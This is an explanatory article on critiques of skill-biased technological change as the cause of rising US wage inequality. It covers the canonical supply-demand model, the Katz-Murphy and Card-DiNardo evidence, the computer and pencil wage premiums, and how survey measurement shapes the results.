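# Critiques of skill-biased technological change as an explanation of wage inequality

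## What does the skill-biased account say, and why was it believed?

Skill-biased technological change is technological change that raises the productivity of more skilled workers relative to less skilled ones, and so raises their relative pay if the supply of each group stays the same. Since the early 1990s most labour economists have treated it as the main reason why wages in the United States, and in several other rich countries, became more unequal after about 1980. They argue that computers and related technologies raised the demand for educated workers faster than schools and colleges could supply them. Critics object that wages changed at times or for groups that the account does not predict, that the result depends on how one measures wages, and that economists have repeatedly had to adjust the model to fit the data. They also object that it leaves out minimum wages, trade unions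 and employers' power to set pay. The dispute matters for policy because a shortage of graduates is a reason to add college places, while weaker wage floors or unions are not. Most of the evidence on both sides is American.

### The rise in inequality

From about 1980 American employers paid a growing premium for a college degree. The college premium is the gap between the wages of college graduates and those of high-school graduates, usually adjusted for age and other traits. Autor, Goldin and Katz (2020) estimate in *Extending the Race between Education and Technology* that college graduates earned about 49 per cent more than high-school graduates in 1979 and about 96 per cent more in 2017 (0.40 and 0.674 in natural logarithms). The premium grew even though college graduates were becoming more common. Acemoglu (2002) reports in *Technical Change, Inequality, and the Labor Market* that they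 made up just over 6 per cent of American workers in 1939 and more than 28 per cent in 1996.

The college premium is only one part of wage inequality. The 90/10 gap compares a worker who earns more than 90 per cent of workers with one who earns more than 10 per cent. By Acemoglu's figures, the better-paid worker earned 266 per cent more in 1971 and 366 per cent more in 1995. The 90/50 and 50/10 gaps cover the upper and lower halves of that range, which can move separately. Residual inequality is the spread of wages among workers with the same education, age and other recorded traits. It is large, since schooling, sex and experience account for only about a third of the differences in American wages. *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987* (Katz and Murphy, 1992), which did most to establish the skill-biased account, found that the residual 90/10 gap widened by about 26 log points among men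 and 21 among women over those 25 years.

Autor and colleagues estimated how much changes in the return to schooling contributed to wage inequality by recalculating 1980 wages with 2017 returns, and 2017 wages with 1980 returns. The change in returns accounted for 57 per cent of the growth in the variance of log wages between those years. The share was 75 per cent up to 2000 but only 38 per cent afterwards, so an explanation of the college premium would account for most of the growth in inequality in the 1980s and 1990s but much less of it since.

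Katz and Murphy used 25 annual rounds of the Current Population Survey, the government's household survey, with records on about 1.4 million workers. They held the mix of sex, schooling and experience fixed when they averaged wages. This guards against composition effects, which are changes in measured pay or inequality caused by a changing mix of workers rather than by changes in pay for given workers. Their figures are all in log points and cover three eight-year periods.

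| Period | Real weekly wage, college graduates | Real weekly wage, high-school graduates | Change in the gap | Growth in graduates' share of labour supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963–71 | +25.5 | +16.7 | +8.8 | +17.8 |
| 1971–79 | −10.1 | +1.4 | −11.5 | +24.1 |
| 1979–87 | +7.7 | −4.0 | +11.7 | +15.6 |

Graduates' relative pay fell in the period when their numbers grew fastest and rose most when that growth was slowest, so supply evidently mattered. But the share of graduates rose in all three periods, which on its own would have pushed their relative pay down each time.

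Katz and Murphy made this point more generally with 64 groups of workers, sorted by sex, schooling and experience. If employers' demand had not changed, the groups that grew relative to others should on the whole have seen their relative pay fall. Comparisons among the years around 1965, 1970, 1975 and 1980 mostly fitted that pattern. But in every comparison with the years around 1985, the groups that had grown most had also gained most in pay, so demand for them must have risen.

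### The canonical model

Economists now call the standard formal version of this reasoning the canonical model. In it the college premium depends only on the relative supply of college labour and a rising trend in the demand for it. Acemoglu's derivation starts from a production function, a formula that links the economy's output Y to the labour that goes into it. Let H be the quantity of skilled (college) labour and L the quantity of unskilled (high-school) labour, and let Aₕ and Aₗ stand for how productive the current technology makes each of them:

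Y = [(Aₗ·L)^ρ + (Aₕ·H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

The parameter ρ, which is below 1, governs how easily employers can swap one kind of worker for the other. The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), is easier to interpret. Production needs the two kinds of labour in nearly fixed proportions when σ is close to zero, and they become practically interchangeable when σ is very large.

The model then assumes competitive labour markets, in which employers go on hiring each kind of worker until the last one adds to output exactly what he or she costs. Each wage equals a marginal product, the derivative of Y with respect to that kind of labour:

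wₕ = Y^(1−ρ) · Aₕ^ρ · H^(ρ−1)

wₗ = Y^(1−ρ) · Aₗ^ρ · L^(ρ−1)

Dividing the skilled wage by the unskilled wage cancels Y. Taking logarithms, and replacing ρ with σ, gives

ln(wₕ/wₗ) = ((σ−1)/σ) · ln(Aₕ/Aₗ) − (1/σ) · ln(H/L)

If D stands for (σ−1) · ln(Aₕ/Aₗ), the demand for skill, this becomes

ln(wₕ/wₗ) = (1/σ) · (D − ln(H/L))

The log premium equals the difference between demand and relative supply, divided by the elasticity of substitution, σ. The higher σ is, the less a given influx of graduates lowers their relative pay.

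The sign of the technology term also depends on σ. An improvement in the technology that skilled workers use raises their relative wage if σ is above 1 and lowers it if σ is below 1. In the extreme case of fixed proportions, if each graduate can suddenly do twice the work, the firm runs short of the other workers it needs alongside them, and those workers' wages rise. Most estimates put σ for college and high-school labour between 1 and 2, which implies that such improvements raise the relative wage of college workers.

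In Acemoglu's version of the model, technological progress raises everyone's wage, but some people's more than others'. This conflicts with the American record, since *Implications of Skill-Biased Technological Change* (Berman, Bound and Machin, 1997) reports that the real wages of young men with twelve or fewer years of schooling fell by 26 per cent between 1979 and 1993. Card and DiNardo, two of the account's best-known critics, describe in *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (2002) a variant that can accommodate the fall. If new machines take over work that unskilled workers used to do, as robots did in manufacturing, the marginal product of those workers can fall. The premium equation is the same in both versions, so estimates of it cannot distinguish between them.

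### Katz and Murphy's estimates

The premium and the relative supply are both observable. The demand term D is not, and Katz and Murphy dealt with this by assuming that it grew along a straight line. They also had to fit everyone into two kinds of labour, which they did by asking whose wages each group's pay had followed over the years. A worker with some college but no degree came out as 0.69 of a high-school graduate plus 0.29 of a college graduate. The regression for 1963–1987 was

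ln(premium) = −0.709 · ln(relative supply) + 0.033 · year + constant

with standard errors of 0.150 and 0.007. Since 0.709 is the estimate of 1/σ, the elasticity of substitution is about 1.41. The equation accounts for about half of the variation in the premium (R² = 0.52), and its worst misses fall between the late 1970s and the early 1980s.

Suppose that the relative supply of college labour grows by 4 per cent a year. This lowers the college premium by about 2.8 log points a year, while the demand trend raises it by 3.3, so the premium rises by about 0.5. If supply growth drops to 2 per cent, it offsets only 1.4 log points of the demand trend, and the premium rises by about 1.9 log points a year, or about 19 in a decade. The contribution of technology is the same in both cases. The premium stays constant only if supply grows by about 4.7 per cent a year.

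This differs from the popular account, in which inequality took off when the personal computer arrived. Acemoglu calls the first the steady-demand hypothesis, where demand for skill rises at a constant pace and the premium jumps because supply grows more slowly. He calls the second the acceleration hypothesis, where demand itself speeds up in the 1970s or 1980s. Katz and Murphy's regression is the classic statement of steady demand. They were "somewhat skeptical" of it themselves, because 25 annual observations that depend on one another are too little evidence to be confident. If the true elasticity were 4, the same data would imply that demand growth slowed in the 1970s and then surged in the 1980s.

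Acemoglu leans towards the view that demand for skill accelerated. He cites work by David Autor, Lawrence Katz and Alan Krueger in which the relative supply of skill grew by 2.36 per cent a year in 1940–70 and by 3.06 per cent in 1970–95, while the premium fell slightly in the earlier period and rose in the later. Under steady demand, faster supply growth should have brought the premium down further. Autor and colleagues instead split the period at 1979, and find supply growth of 3.1 per cent a year before it and 2.13 per cent after. Much of the disagreement is about the 1970s, when large numbers of graduates entered the labour market, because the first comparison includes that decade in the era of rising inequality and the second includes it in the era before.

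### The race between education and technology

The Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen had already described two opposing forces in the 1970s, with technology raising the pay of educated workers and wider access to schooling lowering it. Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz applied this idea to twentieth-century American history in their 2008 book *The Race between Education and Technology*. They argue that demand for educated workers grew throughout the century, while schooling kept up better in some periods than in others.

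For a long time, the supply of educated workers kept up well with demand. American communities built many high schools from about 1910, and the growing supply of graduates helped lower the wage premium for a high-school education over the next half-century. Katz (2025) reports in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology* that Americans born in 1876 averaged 7.3 years of schooling by age 30, while those born in 1951 averaged 13.2, a gain of nearly 0.8 years per decade. The gain slowed to 0.27 years per decade for people born between 1951 and 1993. These later cohorts entered their prime working years after 1980.

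Autor and colleagues used the canonical model to quantify this race between education and technology for 1914–2017, with an estimated elasticity of 1.62. The college premium fell by 2.2 log points per decade between 1939 and 1979, then rose by 7.2 per decade. Slower growth in the supply of college labour accounts for 62 per cent of that swing, and faster growth in demand for the other 38. The thesis still needs technology to explain the rising trend in demand, but it does not need a technological revolution in 1980.

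The policy conclusion is more schooling. On the estimates of Autor and colleagues, a 10 per cent increase in the relative supply of college labour lowers the college premium by around 6 per cent. The benefit in the model is not confined to the people who get the extra education, either: as graduates become more plentiful, the wages of everyone else rise in absolute terms, because each remaining high-school worker has more skilled labour to work with. This made the account attractive to people who disliked rising inequality and were wary of interfering with wages directly. (Katz himself now thinks that the framework needs modifying, since it overpredicts the premium of the 2020s.)

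### Evidence from inside industries

A demand trend estimated from wages and labor supply is just the part of wage changes that labor supply does not explain. Attributing it to technology requires other evidence, and the most persuasive came from looking at who worked in which industry.

If technology had stood still while graduates became more expensive, each industry would have employed a smaller share of them. The economy could then have absorbed the growing number of graduates only if employment had shifted heavily towards industries that use many of them, such as finance or medicine, perhaps because imports had closed factories. Katz and Murphy found instead that the graduate share of employment rose in almost every industry, both over 1963–1987 and within the 1980s. Shifts of employment between industries and occupations explained only about a third of the growth in demand that the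 model required, and the effect of trade was small compared with the growth in the supply of educated workers.

Berman, Bound and Griliches (1993), in *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing Industries*, studied 450 manufacturing industries. Between 1979 and 1989 the number of production workers fell by 2.2 million, or 15 per cent, while the number of non-production workers rose by 3 per cent. Most of the shift towards non-production workers happened within industries, and it was stronger in those that invested more in computers and in research and development. Berman, Bound and Machin later put the within-industry part at 70 per cent of the American shift and 82 per cent of the British one. Employers made this shift even though the relative pay of non-production workers had risen, from 1.53 to 1.57 times that of production workers in the United States (1979–87)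 and from 1.31 to 1.50 times in Britain (1979–90).

Non-production workers include cafeteria staff and delivery drivers as well as engineers, so the category is a crude measure of skill. When researchers matched individuals' census records to their plants, they found that 75 per cent of non-production workers held white-collar jobs and 81 per cent of production workers held blue-collar ones, a decent but imperfect match. A more serious concern is that firms may have upgraded their workforces by sending low-skilled work abroad. Berman and colleagues estimated that foreign outsourcing could explain about 16 per cent of the fall in the production workers' share between 1973 and 1987, and considered that an overestimate. Robert Feenstra and Gordon Hanson, using regressions, had put the figure as high as 51 per cent, which would still leave about half of the fall to other causes.

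Factory visits suggested how new technology could reduce the need for production workers. At a metal-fabrication plant, one operator used to stand at each machine, watching the metal stretch and stopping the machine to adjust it. Under the new system, one operator at a console ran three machines, each three times as fast, so output per worker rose ninefold. At a modernised steel mill, tens of operators and technicians controlled a rolling line in a building where thousands of production workers had once worked. Two plants are too few to establish how common such cases were.

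Edward Leamer also pressed a theoretical objection. In the textbook model of a small economy open to trade, world prices determine the prices of goods and, through them, wages. If one such country alone adopts a skill-biased technology, its industries change their mix of workers, but relative pay stays the same unless the technology favours skill-intensive industries. Berman and colleagues replied that the new technology had spread throughout the developed world at once, and that the developed world as a whole behaves like a closed economy. They found that the share of non-production workers in manufacturing rose in all twelve rich countries in their sample during the 1970s and 1980s, and that the same industries tended to lead in different countries. Of the 36 pairwise correlations between countries, 34 were positive, 13 of them statistically significant. Three industries that adopted microprocessors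 early (electrical machinery, machinery including computers, and printing) accounted for 40 per cent of the skill upgrading within industries.

Computers seemed the obvious cause because wage inequality began its steep rise in the early 1980s, a few years after the first microcomputers appeared. Card and DiNardo report that a quarter of American workers used a computer on the job in 1984 and half did in 1997. College graduates were about twice as likely to use one as workers with only a high-school diploma, who were three to four times as likely as high-school dropouts. Krueger found that people who used computers at work earned more than similar people who did not, though researchers soon disputed what this meant. Autor, Katz and Krueger later found that the graduate share of the wage bill grew faster in industries where computer use spread faster. But Acemoglu points out that these industries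 were already shifting towards educated labour faster than others in the 1960s, before many desks had computers, though at about half the later rate. Some of the apparent effect of computers is therefore the continuation of an older trend.

None of these findings is decisive alone. They convinced economists because they supported the same conclusion and because the main rival explanations of the time, above all trade, seemed too small to account for the rise in wage inequality. Katz now adds natural experiments, such as the introduction of broadband in Norway, to the evidence from industries and plants.

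### What the equation leaves out

The canonical model makes it easy to slide from the claim that skill-biased technology existed to the separate claim that it explains the rise in inequality. Card and DiNardo point out that relative wages in the model can change only because of relative supply or technology. Since the supply of graduates was rising, the model attributes any rise in the premium to technology by construction.

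The skill-biased account assumes that every wage equals a marginal product, which rules out three other things that might move wages. The first is labour-market institutions, the rules and organisations that shape pay, chiefly minimum wages, unions and collective bargaining. The second is rents, which are pay above what a worker could get in the next best job, such as the extra that a profitable firm or a strong union may provide. The third is monopsony power, an employer's ability to pay workers less than they produce without losing all of them.

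Supporters of the account recognised that institutions might also affect wages. *Changes in the Wage Structure and Earnings Inequality* (Katz and Autor, 1999) uses a broader framework of supply, demand and institutions, and allows that wage-setting institutions might directly affect inequality among workers with the same education. Autor and colleagues concede that the faster growth in "demand" after 1979 could partly reflect the loss of the stronger unions and more egalitarian pay norms of earlier decades. They still give technology the primary role, mainly because of skill upgrading within industries and firms. That upgrading is good evidence that demand shifted towards skilled workers, but much weaker evidence for any particular estimate of how much it shifted. If Congress lets inflation erode the minimum wage and the pay of high-school workers at the bottom falls, the college premium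 rises even though the supply of graduates has not changed. A regression like Katz and Murphy's can capture that rise only in its trend or error term.

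## Did wages move when and for whom the theory predicts?

The shift towards graduates inside industries is good evidence that technology raised the demand for skill, but it does not show whether that demand changed wages in the years and for the people the theory predicts. Card and DiNardo tested this in 2002. Nobody can directly observe how skill-biased a technology is, so they had to specify in advance who should gain from it, and the literature offered two answers. In the computer-use version of the theory, computers make their users more productive, so groups that use computers more should pull ahead of groups that use them less. In the skill-price version, new technology raises the return to every kind of skill, including skills that no survey records. Higher pay is then a rough sign of skill, so people who already earn more should pull further ahead.

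Both versions predict a rising college premium. Their predictions differ for women, who used computers more than men but earned less. The table compares the predictions Card and DiNardo drew from each version with what happened to American wages.

| Wage gap | Computer-use version | Skill-price version | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall inequality, 1990s | Wider | Wider | Little change |
| Men over women, college graduates | Wider | Wider | Narrower |
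| Men over women, less educated | Narrower | Wider | Narrower |
| White over Black workers | Wider | Wider | Little change |
| College over high school, older workers | Wider | Wider | Little change |
| Science over humanities graduates, 1980s | Wider | Wider | Narrower |
| High-paying over low-paying industries, 1980s | Unclear | Wider | Little change |

Card and DiNardo admitted that these predictions might be too simple, and some of the failures turn out to matter much more than others.

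### When inequality rose

Card and DiNardo's main measure was the standard deviation of log wages, which summarises how far wages spread around their average. Among men who worked full time all year, it rose only from 0.51 to 0.52 between 1967 and 1980. It then rose by about 0.10 by 1989, and 85 per cent of that rise came before 1985. Similarly, about three-quarters of the growth in the 90/10 gap in hourly pay among all workers between 1979 and 1999 had happened by 1984. None of their three measures of inequality changed noticeably between 1988 and 2000, although the rise in the 1990s is somewhat larger in one government survey than in another.

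Most of the rise in inequality came before most offices had a personal computer, and inequality stopped rising while computers were still spreading fast. IBM launched its personal computer in 1981. Computer use at work doubled between 1984 and 1997, and was only about halfway through that rise in 1989. *How Computers Have Changed the Wage Structure* (Krueger 1991) cites a business survey in which fewer than 10 per cent of establishments had personal computers in 1984 and more than 35 per cent in 1989.

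Appealing to adoption lags makes the theory's problem worse. Firms take years to reorganise work around a new machine, which moves the expected effect on wages into the late 1980s and the 1990s. A more promising defence is that firms need skilled workers most while they are installing a technology and learning to use it, so demand for them jumps during adoption and eases afterwards. The National Bureau of Economic Research's *How Has Computer Use Changed the Labor Market?* reports that the share of workers using a keyboard grew steadily between 1984 and 1993, by an average of 2.4 percentage points a year. If adoption drove inequality, inequality should have kept rising until at least 1993.

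Some economists, including Katz, suggested instead that computer technology became less skill-biased in the 1990s. That is possible, but Card and DiNardo objected that without an independent measure of skill bias, this explanation only restates the wage data. The supply of graduates does not explain the slowdown either. Slower growth in supply helps explain why the college premium began to rise rapidly in the early 1980s, but by Card and DiNardo's index, supply kept growing at the same slow rate of 2 per cent a year through the 1990s, when the premium was flat or rising only slightly.

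Card and DiNardo also raised a weak objection, that productivity did not speed up as one would expect during a technological revolution. Output per hour in American business outside farming grew by about 2.6 per cent a year from 1947 to 1975 but by 1.4 per cent from 1976 to 2000, and its growth was not unusual between 1979 and 1986, when inequality was growing fastest. Krueger had already answered an earlier form of this objection. If computers made their users 10 to 15 per cent more productive, and about 35 per cent of workers used one, total productivity would rise by 3.5 to 5.3 per cent over a decade or more, a gain that other influences could easily hide. Card and DiNardo themselves called the missing acceleration a puzzle but not necessarily a problem, because a technology can raise some workers' productivity while lowering that of others.

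The most effective reply to the timing objection is *Trends in U.S. Wage Inequality* (Autor, Katz and Kearney 2008), which splits the wage distribution in two. In logarithms the 90/10 gap is the sum of the 90/50 gap and the 50/10 gap, so it can stay flat while the other two move in opposite directions. Among men, the 90/50 gap grew almost without a break from 1980 to 2005, by about 1 log point a year. This accounts for about 80 per cent of the growth in the 90/10 gap over those years in both of the government surveys economists normally use. The 50/10 gap widened quickly in the first half of the 1980s and then levelled off or shrank.

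Card and DiNardo called the rise in inequality "an episodic event". That was true of the lower half of the distribution but not the upper half, where inequality rose for 25 years. Autor, Katz and Kearney agreed that the falling real minimum wage contributed to the widening in the lower half in the 1980s. The long rise in the upper half needs a lasting cause, and growing demand for highly educated workers is an obvious candidate.

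This only partly rescues the original theory. Workers in the middle of the distribution use computers more and earn more than workers at the bottom, so both versions predict that the 50/10 gap would also keep growing, but it did not. Pay by education followed a similar pattern. After 1979, the pay of people with postgraduate degrees kept rising relative to that of workers without degrees, but the pay of people with only a four-year degree rose relative to that of high-school graduates only until about 1987. Autor, Katz and Kearney themselves found a "puzzling deceleration" in the demand for college workers in the early 1990s, and they proposed revising the theory so that computers replace workers in the middle. The timing objection therefore still counts against the simple theory, in which technology favours each level of skill over the one below it, but not against every theory in which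 technology raises pay at the top.

### Did computer users earn more?

The computer-use version of the theory had one piece of direct evidence, the wage premium that Krueger found among computer users. He used the October 1984 and October 1989 rounds of the Current Population Survey, which recorded whether people used a computer at work. Users earned 32 per cent more per hour than other workers in 1984 and 38 per cent more in 1989. Adjusting for education, experience, sex, union membership and other traits reduced the gap to 18.5 and 20.6 per cent. When Krueger also compared people only with others in the same broad occupation and industry, the 1989 gap fell to about 11 per cent.

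The obvious worry is that employers give computers to people who would have earned more anyway. Krueger tried several ways of ruling this out:

- He compared people who used a computer only at work with people who used one only at home, since both groups might share the same unrecorded abilities. In 1989 the work-only users earned about 18 per cent more than non-users, and the home-only users 7 per cent more.
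- He looked within a single occupation. Secretaries who used computers earned 6 per cent more than other secretaries in 1984 and 9 per cent more in 1989. He also telephoned temporary-employment agencies, which quoted average hourly rates of $12.77 for a secretary with computer skills and $9.14 for an otherwise identical one without them.
- He used a separate survey of young high-school graduates that recorded their test scores, school grades and parents' education. Adjusting for all of these hardly changed the premium.
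- He noted that the premium did not fall between 1984 and 1989. If employers had first given computers to their best workers, the later users should have been less able on average, and the premium should have shrunk.

The return to a year of schooling rose from about 7.6 per cent in 1984 to 8.6 per cent in 1989. He attributed between a third and a half of that increase to computer use, which was more common among educated workers. This is a large effect if his premium is a true return to computer skills. But the calculation starts in 1984, so it misses the years when overall inequality rose fastest.

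Krueger found that e-mail carried the highest wage premium of all the tasks for which people used computers, and he attributed this to its popularity with senior executives. This result should have been a warning, because his explanation implies that the premium reflected who was sending the e-mail.

DiNardo and Pischke (1997) tested this suspicion in *The returns to computer use revisited*. In three large German surveys, they found a computer premium very similar to the American one. Using the same method, they also found large premiums for calculators, telephones, and pens or pencils. Practically every worker can use a pencil, so employers have no reason to pay extra for the skill. The pencil premium must instead come from unrecorded characteristics of the people who do paperwork or the jobs that involve it. The same could be true of the computer premium. *Computers and the Wage Structure*,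 a Levy Institute study that used different data, also concluded that estimates of the return to computer use are too high. Spitz-Oener wrote in *The Returns to Pencil Use Revisited* (2007) that the pencil result had effectively halted research on the question.

The pencil study shows that a regression of this kind cannot separate the effect of a tool from the effect of the person who uses it. This leaves the claim that computers explain a third to a half of the rising return to schooling without support. The study does not prove that computer skills were worthless, however. Krueger's comparison among secretaries is harder to dismiss, since nearly all of them do paperwork, and the employment agencies were quoting a price for the skill itself.

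The wider theory does not require that using a computer raises a worker's own pay. If computerised offices need more graduates and fewer clerks, competition for graduates raises the pay of all graduates, including those who do not use computers. Krueger left such indirect effects out of his estimates. The evidence for them is that industries that used computers heavily shifted towards educated workers, and the finding that pencil users also earn more does not affect that evidence.

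However, the same point weakens some of Card and DiNardo's own tests, which treat computer use as the sign of who should benefit from computers. A typist at a word processor and an engineer at a design terminal both count as users, but a computer may make the engineer more valuable and the typist easier to do without.

### Men and women, Black and white workers

The gap in average pay between men and women narrowed while other wage gaps grew. Card and DiNardo found that it fell by about 15 points between 1980 and 1992 on each of three measures. This is awkward for the skill-price version, because economists often attribute part of the gap to unrecorded skills such as work experience, and a rise in the price of those skills should have widened it. The narrowing also held down overall inequality. Between 1979 and 1989 the standard deviation of log hourly wages rose from 0.48 to 0.55 among men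 and from 0.42 to 0.51 among women, but only from 0.50 to 0.55 among all workers.

The computer-use version of the theory fits the overall fall in the wage gap between men and women, but not the pattern by education. In 1984, 29 per cent of working women used a computer, compared with 21 per cent of men. Among people with only a high-school diploma, the figures were 28 per cent of women and 13 per cent of men, while male graduates used computers slightly more than female graduates did. The wage gap should therefore have narrowed among high-school workers and widened among graduates, but it fell by 16 to 18 per cent in both groups from 1979 to 2000.

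The effect of computer use is also too small to explain women's gains. Women's lead in computer use was about 13 percentage points in 1997. Even if using a computer raised pay by 20 per cent, that lead would have narrowed the average pay gap between men and women by less than 3 per cent. Card and DiNardo followed the economists Francine Blau and Lawrence Kahn in concluding that something specific to women must have raised their pay. That conclusion is hard to avoid, but it does little to weaken the theory as an explanation of inequality among men or among women, because technology can widen the gap between graduates and others while women gain experience or face less discrimination.

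Racial pay gaps are weaker evidence against the theory. The pay advantage of white men over Black men fell from 28 to 18 per cent during the 1970s, and that of white women over Black women fell from 18 to 4 per cent. Both gaps stopped closing in the 1980s and stayed roughly constant through the 1990s. Card and DiNardo counted this against both versions of the theory, which predicted that the gaps would widen because Black workers earned less and used computers less. But a new force pushing the gaps wider could also have stopped them from closing. Krueger, who compared workers with the same education and other traits, found that Black workers' shortfall in pay grew from about 11 log points in 1984 to 14 in 1989. The computer-use version also predicts only a small change. White workers' lead in computer use was 7 percentage points in 1984 and 11 in 1997, and even at a 20 per cent wage premium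 for using a computer, the 1997 lead would be worth only about 2 per cent of pay.

Comparing industries is a cleaner test of the skill-price version. Some industries pay more than others for workers of the same age, education and sex, and research on American data attributes about half of this variation to lasting differences between the workers. If the price of unrecorded skill rose in the 1980s, the pay gap between those industries and the rest should have widened. Using census records on about 1.1 million workers in 1980 and 1.3 million in 1990, Card and DiNardo estimated the pay premium of each of 224 industries in both years. An industry that paid 10 per cent above the average in 1980 typically paid 9.7 per cent above it in 1990, so the predicted widening did not appear. The test is not conclusive, because industry premiums also contain rents, which falling union membership or deregulation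 can erode, as probably happened in steel and air transport. Such losses might have masked a rise in the price of skill.

### Graduates by field and by age

If computers raised the demand for technical knowledge, graduates in computer science and electrical engineering should have been among those who gained most in the 1980s. Card and DiNardo compared the starting salaries offered to new graduates in different fields. Relative to humanities and social science graduates, technical graduates gained in the 1970s and lost ground in the 1980s, with a clear fall in computer science and electrical engineering. A government survey of recent graduates gave similar results. Technical graduates recovered in the late 1990s, during the information technology boom.

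This striking fact is weaker evidence than it seems. Computers may raise demand more for the managers and accountants who use them than for the specialists who design them. The comparison also does not account for how many people graduated in each field. A rush of students into computing could have lowered starting salaries there even while demand was growing, just as a growing supply of graduates lowered the college premium in the 1970s.

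Differences by age are the more serious problem. Almost all of the rise in the college premium was among younger workers. Among men aged 26 to 35, the gap between college and high-school graduates nearly doubled after the 1970s, while among men aged 45 to 60 it rose by only a few log points. The skill-price version does not explain this difference. It also implies that the wage gap between older and younger workers should have widened, because older workers earn more, but among male graduates it narrowed.

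The computer-use version of the theory fits the data slightly better. In 1989 young male graduates were 3.1 times as likely to use a computer as young men with a high-school diploma, while older male graduates were 2.5 times as likely as older men with a diploma. By 1997, however, the gap in computer use between graduates and others varied less with age, even though the wage gap varied more. Among women, graduates' lead in computer use was about the same at every age, yet the college premium also rose faster for young women than for older women.

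David Card and Thomas Lemieux offered an explanation in 2001 that does not involve computers. The canonical model treats graduates of all ages as interchangeable, but Card and Lemieux assumed that a graduate of 30 is an imperfect substitute for a graduate of 55. Each generation's college premium then depends partly on how many of its members went to college. Since few people go back to college in middle age, that premium lasts through the generation's working life. The slowdown in schooling began with Americans born after 1949, so their college premium should be unusually high and stay high as they age.

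The wage data closely fit an explanation based on the supply of graduates in each generation. In the mid-1980s, the college wage premium was well above its 1970s level only among men aged 26 to 35. By about 1990 this was true of men up to 40, and by the mid-1990s of men up to 45, while the premium for older men was still close to its level twenty years earlier. The higher premium followed people born after 1949 as they aged. Once Card and Lemieux allowed for the supply of graduates in each generation, the return to education was about the same in the mid-1990s as in the mid-1970s. Card and DiNardo concluded that this left little or no room for an acceleration in technological change.

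The finding is a problem for the view that the personal computer set off a surge in demand for graduates. It is much less of a problem for the race between education and technology, where slower growth in the supply of graduates has always been half of the explanation. Britain later provided a test of faster supply growth, because its universities expanded quickly between 1988 and 1994. Goos (2007) found that the expansion lowered the college premium of the youngest British workers, as Card and Lemieux's argument predicts.

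## How far does the answer depend on how wages are measured?

Card and DiNardo concluded that inequality stopped rising in the late 1980s, but their critics saw it keep rising in the upper half of the wage distribution. Part of the disagreement arises because the two main sources of American wage data, both from the Current Population Survey, agree much better about the 1980s than about the 1990s.

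### Two ways of asking about pay

Every March, interviewers for the Current Population Survey ask people how much they earned in the previous calendar year and how many weeks they worked. The March data go back to the mid-1960s, further than any comparable source, but they contain no wage rate, so researchers have to divide a year's earnings by weeks or hours of work. Before 1976, interviewers recorded weeks only in broad bands and did not ask about usual hours, so many researchers study only full-time workers, whose hours vary less.

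The other source covers current pay. Interviewers collected it each May from 1973 to 1978 and have collected it every month since January 1979. About 60 per cent of workers are paid by the hour, and they state their hourly rate. For everyone else, researchers divide usual weekly pay by usual hours. A year of this monthly survey covers about three times as many people as one March survey.

The choice between the March and monthly surveys hardly matters for pay gaps between groups. Lemieux compared the two in *Increasing Residual Wage Inequality* (2006) and gave the details in a draft of that article (2005). The variance of log wages between groups defined by age and education had almost the same level and trend in both surveys. Among men, nearly all of its growth came in the first half of the 1980s. The surveys differ on residual inequality. According to Autor, Katz and Kearney, the two series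 ran in parallel from 1979 to 1994, after which residual inequality kept rising in the March data but flattened in the monthly data.

Lemieux attributes the discrepancy to the March survey, because a worker on the minimum wage knows the hourly rate but may struggle to recall a year's earnings and hours. Interviewers return to the same households in successive months, so he could find people who had answered both sets of questions. Among men paid by the hour, the variance of log wages averaged 0.198 in the monthly survey and was 0.064 higher in the March survey. Among workers not paid by the hour, he found no systematic difference. The share of workers paid by the hour rose by 10 to 15 percentage points between the mid-1970s and the late 1980s, which he estimates could have added up to 0.01 to the growth of the variance in the March data. But that rise came too early to explain much of a gap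 that opened after 1994.

A better explanation may be that the errors themselves grew. If the mistakes people make in the two surveys are unrelated, the covariance between their two answers equals the variance of their true wages, and the remaining variance in each survey is error. Using this method, Lemieux found that the error variance for men grew by 0.018 in the March survey but only 0.004 in the monthly one.

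Autor, Katz and Kearney blame the monthly survey. In 1994 the government replaced its paper questionnaire with a computer-assisted one that had more complicated earnings questions. The share of people who did not answer them rose from 15.3 per cent in 1993 to 23.3 per cent in late 1995 and 31 per cent by 2001, while nonresponse in the March survey rose comparatively little. If the people who refuse are unusually well or badly paid, the spread of wages among those who answer will differ from the true spread. Lemieux's tests show that the monthly survey measures hourly workers' pay more accurately, but they cannot recover the pay of people who declined to give it. The monthly survey is therefore the better guide up to 1993, but its advantage is less certain after that.

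### Capped earnings and the choice of sample

Neither survey records the full pay of its best-paid respondents. The March files capped yearly earnings at $50,000 in the surveys up to 1981 and at $99,999 by the late 1980s, and later applied separate caps to the main job and to other jobs. These caps affect between 1 and 5 per cent of people. Some researchers leave the capped figures as they are, which understates pay at the top. Others multiply them by about 1.4, a rough estimate of what people above the cap earn on average. (Neither method captures the very highest incomes, which economists study through tax records.)

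Card and DiNardo published their results both ways. The table shows the change in the spread of log wages, with the 90/10 gap divided by 2.56 so that it would equal the standard deviation if log wages followed a bell curve.

| Survey and workers | Measure of spread | 1979–89 | 1989–99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| March, full-time full-year men | Standard deviation, caps left alone | +0.07 | 0.00 |
| March, full-time full-year men | Standard deviation, capped pay × 1.4 | +0.05 | +0.04 |
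| March, full-time full-year men | 90/10 gap, rescaled | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| March, all workers | Standard deviation, caps left alone | +0.04 | −0.01 |
| March, all workers | Standard deviation, capped pay × 1.4 | +0.03 | +0.02 |
| Monthly, all workers | Standard deviation, caps left alone | +0.05 | +0.01 |
| Monthly, all workers | Standard deviation, capped pay × 1.4 | +0.06 | 0.00 |
| Monthly, all workers | 90/10 gap, rescaled | +0.07 | −0.01 |

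Inequality grew in the 1980s on every measure, and by more than in the 1990s, but the size of the slowdown is much less certain. Among full-time men, the unadjusted data show no growth in the 1990s, while adjusting for the Census Bureau's caps on earnings gives growth nearly as large as in the 1980s. Half of that 0.04 increase came between 1994 and 1995, when the Bureau changed how it capped earnings, and Card and DiNardo reasonably suspected that this change was responsible. But the 90/10 gap also rose among full-time men in the 1990s, and the caps do not affect it because a worker at the 90th percentile earns less than the cap.

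The monthly survey also has a break between 1993 and 1994, when its questionnaire changed and the standard deviation jumped by about 0.01 among men and 0.02 among women. Without the jump, inequality in the 1990s hardly changed among men and rose by only about 0.01 among women.

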